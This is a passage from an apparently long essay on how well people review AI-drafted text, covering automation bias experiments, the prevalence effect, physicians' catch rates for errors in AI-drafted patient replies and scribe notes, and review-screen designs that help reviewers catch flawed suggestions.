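Opponents in a lawsuit can demand saved drafts, so departments may prefer to delete them. But a difference between the draft and the final report may be the evidence a defendant needs.

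### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) makes the best-known objection to relying on a human operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can likewise absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

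One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators believed it had closed because a control room light had gone out, but the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators. A supervisor who treats an Accept click as proof of review misreads a signal in a similar way.

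Draft One could easily make the officer a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Axon's log labels the officer's signed statement a "liability disclosure", and the user guide capitalizes "YOUR" when telling officers that careful review is their responsibility. Yet Axon built the tool and the department chose its settings, and the officer who signs may have had no say in either.

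Ben Green took the objection further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Green also argued that the policies make faulty systems easier to adopt, because officials can point to the human as a safeguard and vendors can escape responsibility. A review step can therefore do more harm than no review, since an agency without a reviewer to point to might not have adopted the system.

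Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and get public approval of both before using it. For Draft One, that evidence would include how many invented facts officers leave in the reports they sign, which a department has no good way to measure if it discards the drafts.

The objection is strong, but it does not apply to every reviewer. The two Lexos lawyers who never read the briefs could have read them, and checking a citation takes minutes. Nothing misled them the way the light misled the operators at Three Mile Island. An officer who was at the scene often knows things that the vendor and the department do not, and can discard the draft. If that officer did not have to answer for the report, no one who was at the scene would be vouching for it.

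Elish and Green are most persuasive about reviewers who lacked one of the conditions for adopting a text, such as a doctor with two minutes per note. Responsibility should then move towards whoever took away the reviewer's time, power or knowledge. In the doctor's case, that is the clinic that set the schedule. Rule 11 already spreads responsibility in a limited way, because a law firm ordinarily shares it when one of its lawyers breaks the rule.

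Police1 describes a randomized trial with 85 officers and 755 police reports in which AI assistance did not significantly reduce writing time. One possible reason is that checking and correcting the drafts takes up the time that AI drafting saves. If so, a department that requires faster reports leaves officers less time for review.

### What vendors could answer for

A vendor decides whether its software marks the deletion of a buyer's invoice condition, though it cannot know whether the buyer still wants that condition. It would be fair to hold vendors responsible if their software fails to show reviewers every change, including changes to comments and formulas, or fails to keep the old version. Vendors could also be required to publish how often their software's edits are wrong and how many of those errors reviewers miss, because customers need those figures to decide how much time to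 allow for review.

Vendors should also answer for safeguards that fail. EFF found that Axon had told a Colorado police department about a bug that let officers get around Draft One's safeguards at least three times.

Current law requires little of this. SB 524 restricts what vendors can do with police data, but it requires the officer to vouch for the facts and the department to keep the draft. A duty on customers can still change a product. In 2025 EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply with the bill, and Axon's guide says the option to keep drafts exists to support such legislation.

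The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if nobody proves negligence. A patient injured because of a wrong dose in an AI-drafted note might have a claim against the vendor as well as the clinic. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the buyer who paid without an invoice. That buyer would have to rely on its agreement with the vendor, which may limit what the vendor has to pay.

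## Why reviewers accept wrong edits

A lawyer who sees "on receipt of a compliant invoice" struck through has all the information needed to reject the change. If they accept it anyway, they may have read carelessly, as they might have read a clause typed by a colleague, or they may have read less carefully because software wrote the clause, which is automation bias. An observer can't tell which of these happened.

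People miss errors in text even without automation. They read for meaning, so they overlook a doubled "the", and in their own writing they see what they meant to write. To measure how much automation adds to these misses, an experimenter needs a comparison group that does the same checking without it.

### Gauges that were always right

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick included such a group in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty students each used a simple flight simulator, following a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. They pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map never were.

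Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports an experiment in which a computer aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Both groups had the same gauges and the same tedious task, so ordinary inattention cannot explain the difference.

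Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, although the gauges or the map contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. Students without the aid received no instructions, so there is no baseline for the 65% rate, and some of these errors may be due to carelessness.

On average, the students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, below the actual figure of 94%. A small-print warning that an AI system can make mistakes is therefore unlikely to change much, because people can believe it and still follow the system.

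Students with the aid also scored higher overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84 for those without it, because it helped on the 88 events where it was correct. A company that looked only at these totals would buy the aid, which is reasonable if all errors are about equally serious. In a contract, though, correcting five typos does not make up for losing one condition.

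### Attention, experts and training

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed two decades of such experiments. Researchers had usually studied automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

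Complacency appears mainly when people have several things to do at once. They take attention away from whatever seems to need it least, such as a system that has worked well for the past hour. A lawyer with twenty minutes left before a call will probably spend them on the clauses still to be negotiated and skim the ones the AI system has supposedly only tidied up. Skimming usually causes no harm, which strengthens the habit.

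A reviewer's attention can also fail while they are looking at the right place. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss people who looked at information that contradicted an automated aid and followed the aid anyway. A reviewer can similarly see that words have been struck out without considering what those words did. Even eye-tracking data therefore could not prove that someone had reviewed a clause, and a record of how far they scrolled is much weaker evidence.

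Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners show automation bias, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. For example, in a simulated flight described by Aviation Today, experimenters reminded professional pilots that they had five other indicators of an engine fire, then displayed a false fire message. Almost all of the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

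Training may help slightly more than they concluded. Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students. Those who learned beforehand about the two kinds of error that automation encourages followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who had the usual training. However, they did not miss fewer of the events the aid failed to announce. A plausible reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while nothing on the screen shows that the aid has missed an event.

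Expertise does help reviewers when they use it. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), clinical experts labelled medical text using software suggestions. When the software picked out the right words but gave them the wrong label, the median expert accepted 17% of the suggestions unchanged. Rates varied widely even among these experts, with one accepting 8% and another 58%.

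Some of the mistakes had little to do with medical knowledge. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested the label "persistence", defined as mental perseverance. Ten users accepted it. They surely knew that the definition didn't describe a cough, but the word matched and the label looked right at a glance.

One version of the software also highlighted wrong passages, some of them obviously wrong. Its users accepted wrong labels about as often as everyone else, so seeing the bad highlights did not make them noticeably more suspicious of the labels. Similarly, a reviewer who has just deleted a ridiculous sentence from an AI draft may be no more careful with the next one.

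### A business letter in Word

The closest early test of document review came from Dennis Galletta and colleagues in 2005. They asked 65 students at an American university to correct a business letter in Word 2003. Word's spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 of them and off for the other 28.

The letter contained five mistakes that Word flagged, five pieces of correct wording that Word flagged as mistakes, and five mistakes that Word did not flag, such as "Go ahead with the complete role-out". The researchers counted the errors of each type that remained when a student had finished. They also divided the students into stronger and weaker writers, using the verbal scores from their university admission tests.

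| Item in the letter | Word's response | Effect of turning the checker on | Resulting kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real mistake | Flagged | Fewer mistakes left, especially by weaker writers | None |
| Correct wording | Flagged | More students spoiled it | Commission |
| A real mistake | Not flagged | Stronger writers left about twice as many | Omission |

As its makers intended, the checker helped weaker writers do about as well as stronger ones on the mistakes it flagged. Without it, the weaker writers did much worse than the stronger ones on those mistakes.

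The false alarms hurt both stronger and weaker writers. The two groups did about equally well on these passages without the checker, but both did far worse with it because they followed Word's advice and changed correct wording. This is a commission error, and the group without the checker provides the baseline that Skitka's experiment lacked.

Stronger writers working without the checker found the most mistakes of the kind Word did not flag. The most surprising result was that, with the checker on, they did no better than weaker writers. They could find "role-out" but apparently took the absence of a wavy line as a sign that the sentence was fine. The researchers had set out to warn weaker writers, but their warning ended up applying to all writers.

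A diff can mislead a reader in the same way, since it doesn't mark the clause that still charges interest from the 46th day. The diff does mark the deletion in the payment clause, so accepting that deletion is closer to what happened with Word's false alarms.

The experiment was small, with an average of about 16 people in each combination of writing ability and checker setting. It also used a single letter in which Word was wrong about ten of the fifteen planted items, a much higher error rate than most users would have seen in ordinary work. An AI editor makes fewer silly mistakes, so people have better reasons to trust it. But accepting a mistake also takes less effort, because the AI editor has already written the replacement, whereas Word 2003 underlined a phrase and left the writer to change it.

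### What makes accepting easy

Judging an edit takes more effort than accepting it. The lawyer can accept the shortened clause with a click, but judging it means comparing it with the old one, remembering why the invoice condition was there and deciding whether it still matters.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how people review AI output when disagreeing with it takes more work. In the study, 2,784 people checked carbon dioxide figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Requiring some participants to correct each figure they flagged as wrong made them more likely to accept wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, although a bonus is a weaker incentive for a crowdworker than the risk of losing a licence is for a lawyer.

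Rejecting an AI edit in a document editor often takes more work than accepting it. Suppose a lawyer asks for a 30-day payment term, and the preview of the rewritten clause leaves out a condition about the invoice. If the lawyer rejects the whole clause, they have to type in the 30 days by hand. Even a lawyer who notices the omission might persuade themselves that the condition is implied and accept the edit.

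*Authority.* Skitka explains in Aviation Today that people tend to think of computers as smarter than themselves and to obey them much as they would a person in charge. Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or any other demographic factor they measured. Sceptics caught more errors than people who liked automation. Participants answered the attitude questions at least a week before the task, so doing the task could not have shaped their answers. But the experimenters could not assign people to be sceptical, and sceptics may also be more careful in general.

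Some deference to the model is reasonable. When Opus 5 edits Word documents better than the average person, a reviewer who disagrees with it about a footnote should consider that they might be wrong. But a good average record is weak evidence of whether the buyer needs a particular invoice condition, and the reviewer may have information about this that the model lacks.

Skitka suggests that people make less effort when they share responsibility with a computer, just as they clap less loudly in a group than alone. In the 1999 experiment, students who felt that the aid had let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But they answered this question after the flights, so some may have been trying to explain their mistakes.

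Adding a second human did not help either. In Skitka's follow-up, 48 pairs made as many errors as 48 students working alone, even though both members were responsible for watching the screen. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, just as a second reviewer in an office has other work. A company that sends every AI-edited contract to two people may not double its protection.

Fluent prose can lead reviewers to accept wrong edits. When people write, polish is some evidence of care. A clause with a missing verb makes a lawyer wonder what else the drafter got wrong. Language models write smooth sentences whether or not the content is right, so the reader gets no such warning.

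*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece with an AI system that kept suggesting the next words. The interviewer replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking when a suggestion appeared. One writer said they had started to believe the suggestions because the vocabulary and sentence construction sounded like someone "learned or knowledgeable in the topic". Two said they read suggestions in full at first but later pressed Tab to accept them before reaching the end.

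Reviewers tend to keep text that is already on the page. One of the writers called the suggestions "more like a default", and another accepted some because they "just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say". The shortened payment clause meets this very low standard, because "within 30 days of acceptance" doesn't contradict a request for 30 days.

The evidence is strongest for effort, because Beck and colleagues varied it experimentally. The evidence for authority and shared responsibility comes mainly from correlations and general psychology, and the evidence for fluency and defaults in this setting comes from interviews. A single careless click may have several of these causes, but remedies usually address one or two. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), for example, has students decide on suggestions one at a time.

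### When errors become rare

When an AI system makes fewer mistakes, its reviewer gets less practice at finding them. Research on visual search suggests that this makes each remaining mistake easier to miss.

In experiments reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one. They missed 30% when only one display in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

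The usual explanation is that people learn when to stop looking. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains that after many displays with no tool, people give up sooner, so when a tool does appear, they often stop before their eyes reach it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners and has been hard to reduce.

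People miss more targets when targets are rare overall, and they also miss more of any particular kind that is rare. In a game described in Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly catches an AI system's formatting mistakes could therefore be right to feel alert and still miss the one edit in a thousand that drops a condition.

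Does a better AI system then leave more errors in the finished document? The share of edits that are wrong and get past the reviewer is

s = p × m(p)

where p is the share of edits that are wrong and m(p) is the share of those that the reviewer misses at that error rate. Suppose reviewers missed wrong edits at the rates in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment. Of 1,000 edits from a system that is wrong half the time, 500 would be wrong and 35 would get through. Of 1,000 edits from a system that is wrong 1% of the time, 10 would be wrong and 3 would get through.

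Each error from the better system is about four times as likely to survive review, but the document is still much better. The reviewer contributes far less, because the same reading catches seven errors with the better system and 465 with the worse one. That makes it harder to persuade anyone, including the reviewer, that the reading is worth doing carefully.

A better system could leave more errors behind only if the miss rate rose by a larger factor than the error rate fell. In an invented example, if errors fell from 10% to 8% of edits while the share the reviewer missed rose from 10% to 15%, the number that got through would rise from 10 to 12 per thousand edits. The visual search results suggest the miss rate would rise more slowly than this, since making targets fifty times rarer raised it only about fourfold. The bigger danger is that an organisation sees a lower error rate and starts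 using the system for documents where a single missed error could do serious harm.

It isn't certain that the prevalence effect applies to text. In the nearest experiment, described by Kaspersky, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock varied the share of emails with malicious attachments. Participants handled 300 emails each, and attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they were more common. But there were only 33 participants, all students, and spotting a malicious attachment is quite different from noticing that a contract has lost a condition.

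There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect in documents. Someone searching a picture can stop before seeing the target, whereas a diff takes the reader directly to each change. Document reviewers can also usually go back and change a decision. In one version of the visual search experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught many of their own misses, because they had noticed the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit.

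However, a person looking for a tool knows what one looks like, whereas a reviewer has to work out whether each deletion matters and can stop doing this while still looking through the marks. The effect therefore seems most likely when someone reviews hundreds of similar edits in a row, and less likely when a user checks one clause they have just asked for. Finding out how many errors people catch in current AI drafts would require measurements on those drafts.

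### When the reviewer's standard moves

In the cases so far, the reviewer knew what the text should say but failed to compare the edit with it. An AI system can also change the reviewer's idea of what the text should say, and then even careful reading may not help.

Bhat and colleagues interviewed people who wrote about whether social media is good for society. As they wrote, they received suggestions from an AI system that the researchers had instructed to take one side. Before the first suggestion appeared, the writers drew on their own experience, such as friends made during the pandemic. Afterwards, they spent much of their time deciding whether they agreed with the suggestions. One had planned to write mostly about the positives but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

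They also felt in control because they could reject or rewrite anything. One noticed drifting from a neutral position but didn't mind, because they could always change the text back. But being able to reject suggestions did not give them control over which arguments the system raised or left out.

Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern in records of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, some with an AI system and some without. People whose AI system was critical of social media wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those whose system was favourable wrote more about connecting with people around the world. On average, the AI system supplied about 31% of the text but saved them only about 7.5% of their time. Suggestions were on screen for nearly two minutes of a roughly four-minute session, so many participants probably read them. But they were judging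 whether each suggestion was acceptable, a standard that many different suggestions could meet.

The records came from an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, who also asked participants for their own opinions after the writing task. Writing with an opinionated AI system moved those opinions towards the system's side, often without the writers noticing. Later research found similar shifts on other social issues. Bengio and colleagues cite the shift in writers' opinions as an example of automation bias in everyday use of AI.

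It is debatable whether this is automation bias. Some of the writers may have changed their minds because they read a good argument, which is not a mistake. The experiments also used a model that researchers had deliberately made one-sided, on a question with no correct answer. An ordinary request to tighten a paragraph puts much less pressure on a writer's opinions. Opinions reported straight after a writing task also may not last.

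The payment clause is fairly well protected from this kind of drift because the old wording is on record and somebody in finance will know whether the buyer needs an invoice. The risk is greater where the only standard is the writer's own judgment. Suppose a manager writes that an employee "sometimes misses deadlines", and an AI system asked to improve the style changes this to "struggles with time management". The manager thinks of two late reports and decides that the new version is fair, but the new wording influenced what they looked for in their memory.

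## How often reviewers catch errors in AI drafts

To measure how often reviewers catch errors, researchers have to know which parts of a draft are wrong before anyone reviews it. The simplest way is to choose or plant the errors.

### Four wrong replies out of 18

A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* examined how often physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians in a simulation reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit each reply before sending it. Four replies contained serious errors. One had a typo in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes,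 for a stomach bug.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the four wrong drafts, and so caught about a third. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only five noticed the one in the reply about the child. One physician corrected all four drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the drafts containing errors without editing them. Since at least 65% left each error in, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and still missed the error. An edit therefore doesn't show that a reviewer caught the error, since they may have improved the greeting and left dangerous advice unchanged. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

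The study was small. If 7 of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 18% to 57%. All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so the results can't show how much of the problem was automation bias. Some of them might have overlooked the ketoacidosis even if they had written the reply from scratch.

In ordinary practice, physicians can also ignore the draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they sent. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used the AI's draft 19.4% of the time. Errors in unused drafts do no harm, but a catch rate from a simulation doesn't account for this.

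### How many clinical notes start out wrong

There is more research on AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. But most of these studies count errors in the draft before a clinician reviews it, so they provide little evidence of how many errors clinicians catch.

In August, Fox, Markham and colleagues (*One note in three*, 2026) put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one of these calls, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash.

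To count the errors, one AI model proposed thousands of candidates, and a panel of AI models then threw out every one it could defensibly reject. Two clinicians checked samples of what remained and agreed with 32 of 33 findings. However, one of them also judged nine of the rejected candidates and considered all nine real errors. Between 28% and 97% of a sample of the notes contained an error, depending on how strict the standard was.

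Published error rates are hard to compare. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) cites a study that found errors in 70% of draft notes, but that rate could reflect a worse scribe or a stricter reviewer. A scribe vendor's study, described by Fox and colleagues, found invented content in 31% of AI notes and also in 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits.

The severity of errors matters more than their number. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians at UC Davis Health in California assess 356 AI drafts from their own consultations in 2024. About a third of the drafts had some error, most often an omission, and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician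 had not proposed, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

The true rate of serious errors may have been higher, because the study counted only errors that the physicians noticed. The physicians were in a good position to notice errors, though, because they had been in the room and usually assessed the draft on the same day.

### What clinicians change before signing

The scribe's vendor also recorded how much physicians at UC Davis edited the AI's notes. Of the 960 notes with data, physicians left 14.9% unchanged. They changed a median of 9% of the AI's words, and averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found a similar spread, with a small group of clinicians who changed very little and another who edited heavily.

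The physicians found nothing wrong with about two-thirds of the drafts they assessed, so a careful reader would leave many notes unedited. The lack of edits therefore doesn't show that a note went unread.

Heavy editing does not mean that a clinician is catching errors. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Irvine, used the Myers diff algorithm to compare AI drafts of 200 notes with the final versions. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses (a passage could involve several). Only 7.2% involved changes in tone or certainty. In one example, a clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg.

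This is encouraging because it shows that clinicians do edit the parts of a note that affect treatment. But the sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, and the researchers did not look for remaining errors, so it is unknown how many wrong doses other clinicians missed for each one that was corrected.

A change to a diagnosis is not always a correction, either. The same group interviewed 30 clinicians about why they edit the drafts (*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen mentioned protecting the record's accuracy, 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements, and 26 mentioned making notes more professional or quicker to review.

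Some accuracy problems were alarming, such as a note that gave a patient their spouse's transplant history. Clinicians also edited drafts to protect themselves. One writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" in case the diagnosis turns out differently. Such habits may partly explain why *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians added expressions of uncertainty to AI drafts more often than they removed them. Some of these edits also correct mistakes, as when the clinician said "possibly" and the AI wrote a definite diagnosis.

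### Errors left after review

Few studies measure the errors that remain after review, which requires comparing the signed note with what happened in the consultation. Klang (2026) argues that evaluations of AI scribes concentrate on the first draft, although people and other AI tools later copy and summarise the signed note, including its errors. Even the UC Davis pilot, which recorded both errors and edits, doesn't report whether the edits removed the errors.

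*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these are shares of notes, review fixed almost nine in ten of the affected ones, a far better result than Biro's physicians achieved.

Speech-recognition errors may be easier to catch, though, because a misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, while a language model's mistakes tend to read well. O'Kane and colleagues also point out that omissions are especially hard to find.

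In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a simulation study of a conversational medical AI system called g-AMIE, supervising physicians often edited the system's notes, mainly to shorten and tidy them. An independent panel compared the edited and unedited notes and found no significant improvement in the quality of care, including whether the diagnoses and treatment plans were appropriate. The physicians may have missed errors, or there may have been few to correct. The comparison can't show which without a count of the errors in the drafts.

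Another vendor's study, also described by Fox and colleagues, has the same ambiguity. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, and clinicians working without its help found them in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the software may have flagged things that didn't matter.

### Teaching assistants who overruled the AI

Reviewers were much more active in a randomised trial reported in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026). Eleven teaching assistants on an economics course at the University of Michigan gave feedback on essays by 354 students. Each assistant used an AI tool called FeedbackWriter for one of two assignments and worked without AI suggestions for the other. For each marking criterion, the tool highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the criterion and suggested a comment. The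 comment box stayed empty until the assistant inserted a suggestion or wrote something.

The assistants reversed 11.3% of the AI's judgments and kept the rest. They also edited 806 comments after inserting them, some written by the AI and some from a bank of earlier feedback. Another language model, which the researchers had checked against human ratings, rated 97.6% of the comments accurate when assistants had AI help and 96.0% when they did not. Students who received the AI-assisted comments revised their essays better, by about half a standard deviation, but did no better on a later quiz.

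This trial had no planted errors, so its data can give only a rough upper limit on the catch rate. An expert checked 60 essays against all the criteria, and the AI agreed with the expert 84.6% of the time. If the expert was right, about 15.4% of the AI's judgments were wrong. The assistants reversed 11.3% of all the AI's judgments, so if every reversal was correct, they caught about three-quarters of the errors. The real figure could be much lower, and the expert may have read the criteria more strictly than the assistants did.

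Three things made errors easier to catch than in Biro's simulation. Each judgment had a written criterion to check it against, and the assistants said they formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's. The AI also tended to be too strict. One assistant preferred this, saying that if the AI wrongly passed something, "I might skip over something."

Reversals fell from more than four per essay on the first assignment to fewer than one on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute this to clearer marking criteria, which made the AI more accurate. That is plausible, especially since different assistants used the tool each time and so had not grown tired of it. But a company that saw only corrections falling couldn't tell whether the AI had improved or reviewers had stopped checking.

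Many of the students who tested TreeWriter often accepted its changes without a close look. Zhang and colleagues did not count how often this happened or how many of the accepted changes were wrong. In the editing task, the article wasn't the students' own and a bad edit had no consequences, so they had little reason to be thorough.

TreeWriter's users could spot problems when they looked. One student, writing their own essay, noticed that the AI had changed a point about plagiarism into one about cheating. In a later two-month trial with researchers, a participant said that AI paragraphs "read fine at first glance" but were wordy and repetitive on closer reading.

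### How many errors survive

A catch rate is easier to judge when it is applied to a whole document. Let n be the number of edits, p the share that are wrong and c the catch rate, so that the reviewer misses a share 1 − c of the wrong edits. The expected number of errors left in the document is

np(1 − c)

An edit leaves no error with probability 1 − p(1 − c). If the edits are independent, all n of them leave no error with that probability multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one error survives is

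1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ

Suppose an AI system makes 40 edits to a contract, 5% of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches 35% of the errors. On average, 1.3 errors remain after review, and there is a 73% chance that at least one does. The 35% catch rate comes from an experiment with students, described in the next section, and is close to that of Biro's physicians. The table shows the results for other values.

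| Edits that are wrong | Catch rate | Expected errors left in 40 edits | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% (no review) | 2.0 | 87% |
| 5% | 35% | 1.3 | 73% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1% | 0% (no review) | 0.4 | 33% |
| 1% | 35% | 0.26 | 23% |

A reviewer who catches 35% of the wrong edits only reduces the chance of a flawed contract from 87% to 73%. To get that chance below 10% with the same AI system, the reviewer would have to catch about 95% of them. Using an AI system that makes one-fifth as many wrong edits, even with no review, would reduce the chance of a flawed contract more than a 35% catch rate does.

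The same calculation works for clinical notes. O'Kane and colleagues cite research that found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes. If reviewers caught 35% of these errors, a 40-sentence note would have about a 32% chance of still containing invented content after review.

Independence is a strong assumption, because AI errors often come in clusters. For example, a system may apply the same wrong interpretation of a request throughout a document. Clustering doesn't change the average number of surviving errors, but it concentrates them in fewer documents. If all the wrong edits in the contract example fell in one contract out of ten, nine would have no errors and the tenth would have 13 surviving errors on average. Someone might well notice that something was wrong with that contract.

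The formula also gives every error the same weight, so a stray comma counts as much as a lost invoice condition. It leaves out changes the AI system should have made but didn't, and correct edits that the reviewer spoils.

### Why ordinary catch rates may be lower

Studies with planted errors may overstate how well reviewers catch errors in ordinary work. In Biro's simulation, four of the 18 drafts, or 22%, contained a serious error, compared with 5.3% of the notes at UC Davis. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes the same problem when clinicians use highly accurate software. Biro and colleagues, quoted in Medical Economics, suggest that even their physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

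These studies also tend to leave out subtle and debatable errors, because a planted error has to be clear enough for the researchers to mark a reviewer wrong for missing it. Participants know they are being studied, whereas a physician answering messages between patients is unobserved and has more distractions.

A simulation could also underestimate reviewers. Physicians have less at stake when the patients are fictitious, and with real patients they may remember something that contradicts the draft. Such memories probably help more with a clinician's own notes than with a message from a stranger. On balance, a catch rate from a short exercise with many errors is still probably too optimistic for someone checking hundreds of drafts that are nearly always right.

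A hospital could estimate how often its reviewers catch errors in AI drafts by comparing a random sample of signed notes with the matching recordings and drafts, provided it keeps all three long enough.

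## Changes to the review step that help people catch errors

The 35% catch rate in the contract example comes from students who decided which of an AI system's suggestions to use in their own writing. Other students in the same experiment had to write a reason for each decision, and they caught 59% of the flawed suggestions.

### Writing a reason for each decision

Yan Tao, Jennifer Meyer and René Kizilcec describe the experiment in *Think Before You Accept*. Students in a data science course at a US university spent 20 minutes writing a short proposal for a data analysis that could help settle a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1 then generated eight suggestions for improving each proposal.

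Four of the eight suggestions were sound. The researchers designed the other four to be wrong in ways common in AI feedback: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure that put the hypothesis after a long background section. Every student saw all eight at once, with a note that AI content can include mistakes.

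Students received one of three decision screens at random. The first let them accept all the suggestions, reject all of them or accept some, much as commercial assistants do. The second had them accept or reject each suggestion separately. The third also had them write a short reason for each decision.

| Decision screen | Students | Accepted all eight | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted | Median time, excluding students who accepted all eight |
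|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all, none or some | 62 | 32% | Not measured | Not measured | Not reported |
| Separate decisions | 65 | 31% | 65% | 81% | 121 seconds |
| Separate decisions with reasons | 64 | 16% | 41% | 86% | 297 seconds |

The researchers had expected separate decisions to make students more selective, but almost as many accepted everything as on the accept-all screen. A product that replaces its Accept All button with forty Accept buttons may just get forty quick clicks. (Separate decisions may still have helped the students who were already selective. A software fault stopped students who chose "some" on the accept-all screen from picking more than one suggestion, so there is nothing to compare them with.)

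Asking for reasons worked much better. Students accepted fewer flawed suggestions of all four kinds, and they accepted sound ones at least as often as before. Both rates matter, because a screen that made people reject everything would catch every error but would be useless, since it would also lose every sound suggestion.

In a contract with 40 edits, 5% of them wrong, raising the catch rate from 35% to 59% lowers the chance that at least one error survives from 73% to 56%. That is a good improvement for one extra text box, but the contract is still more likely than not to contain an error. The benefit could be larger or smaller in practice, because half of the students' suggestions were flawed, far more than current AI systems normally produce. The researchers say that only the difference between the screens is meaningful, not the rates themselves.

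The main drawback of requiring reasons is that review takes longer. Students who did not accept every suggestion took about 22 seconds longer per suggestion when they had to give reasons. At that rate, reviewing 40 edits would take about 15 minutes longer, which is reasonable for an important contract but hard to justify for minor punctuation fixes.

Students spent some of the extra time typing without much thought. Ten students wrote reasons and still accepted all eight suggestions, taking a median of 123 seconds. Their reasons were short, and some students used the same reason several times.

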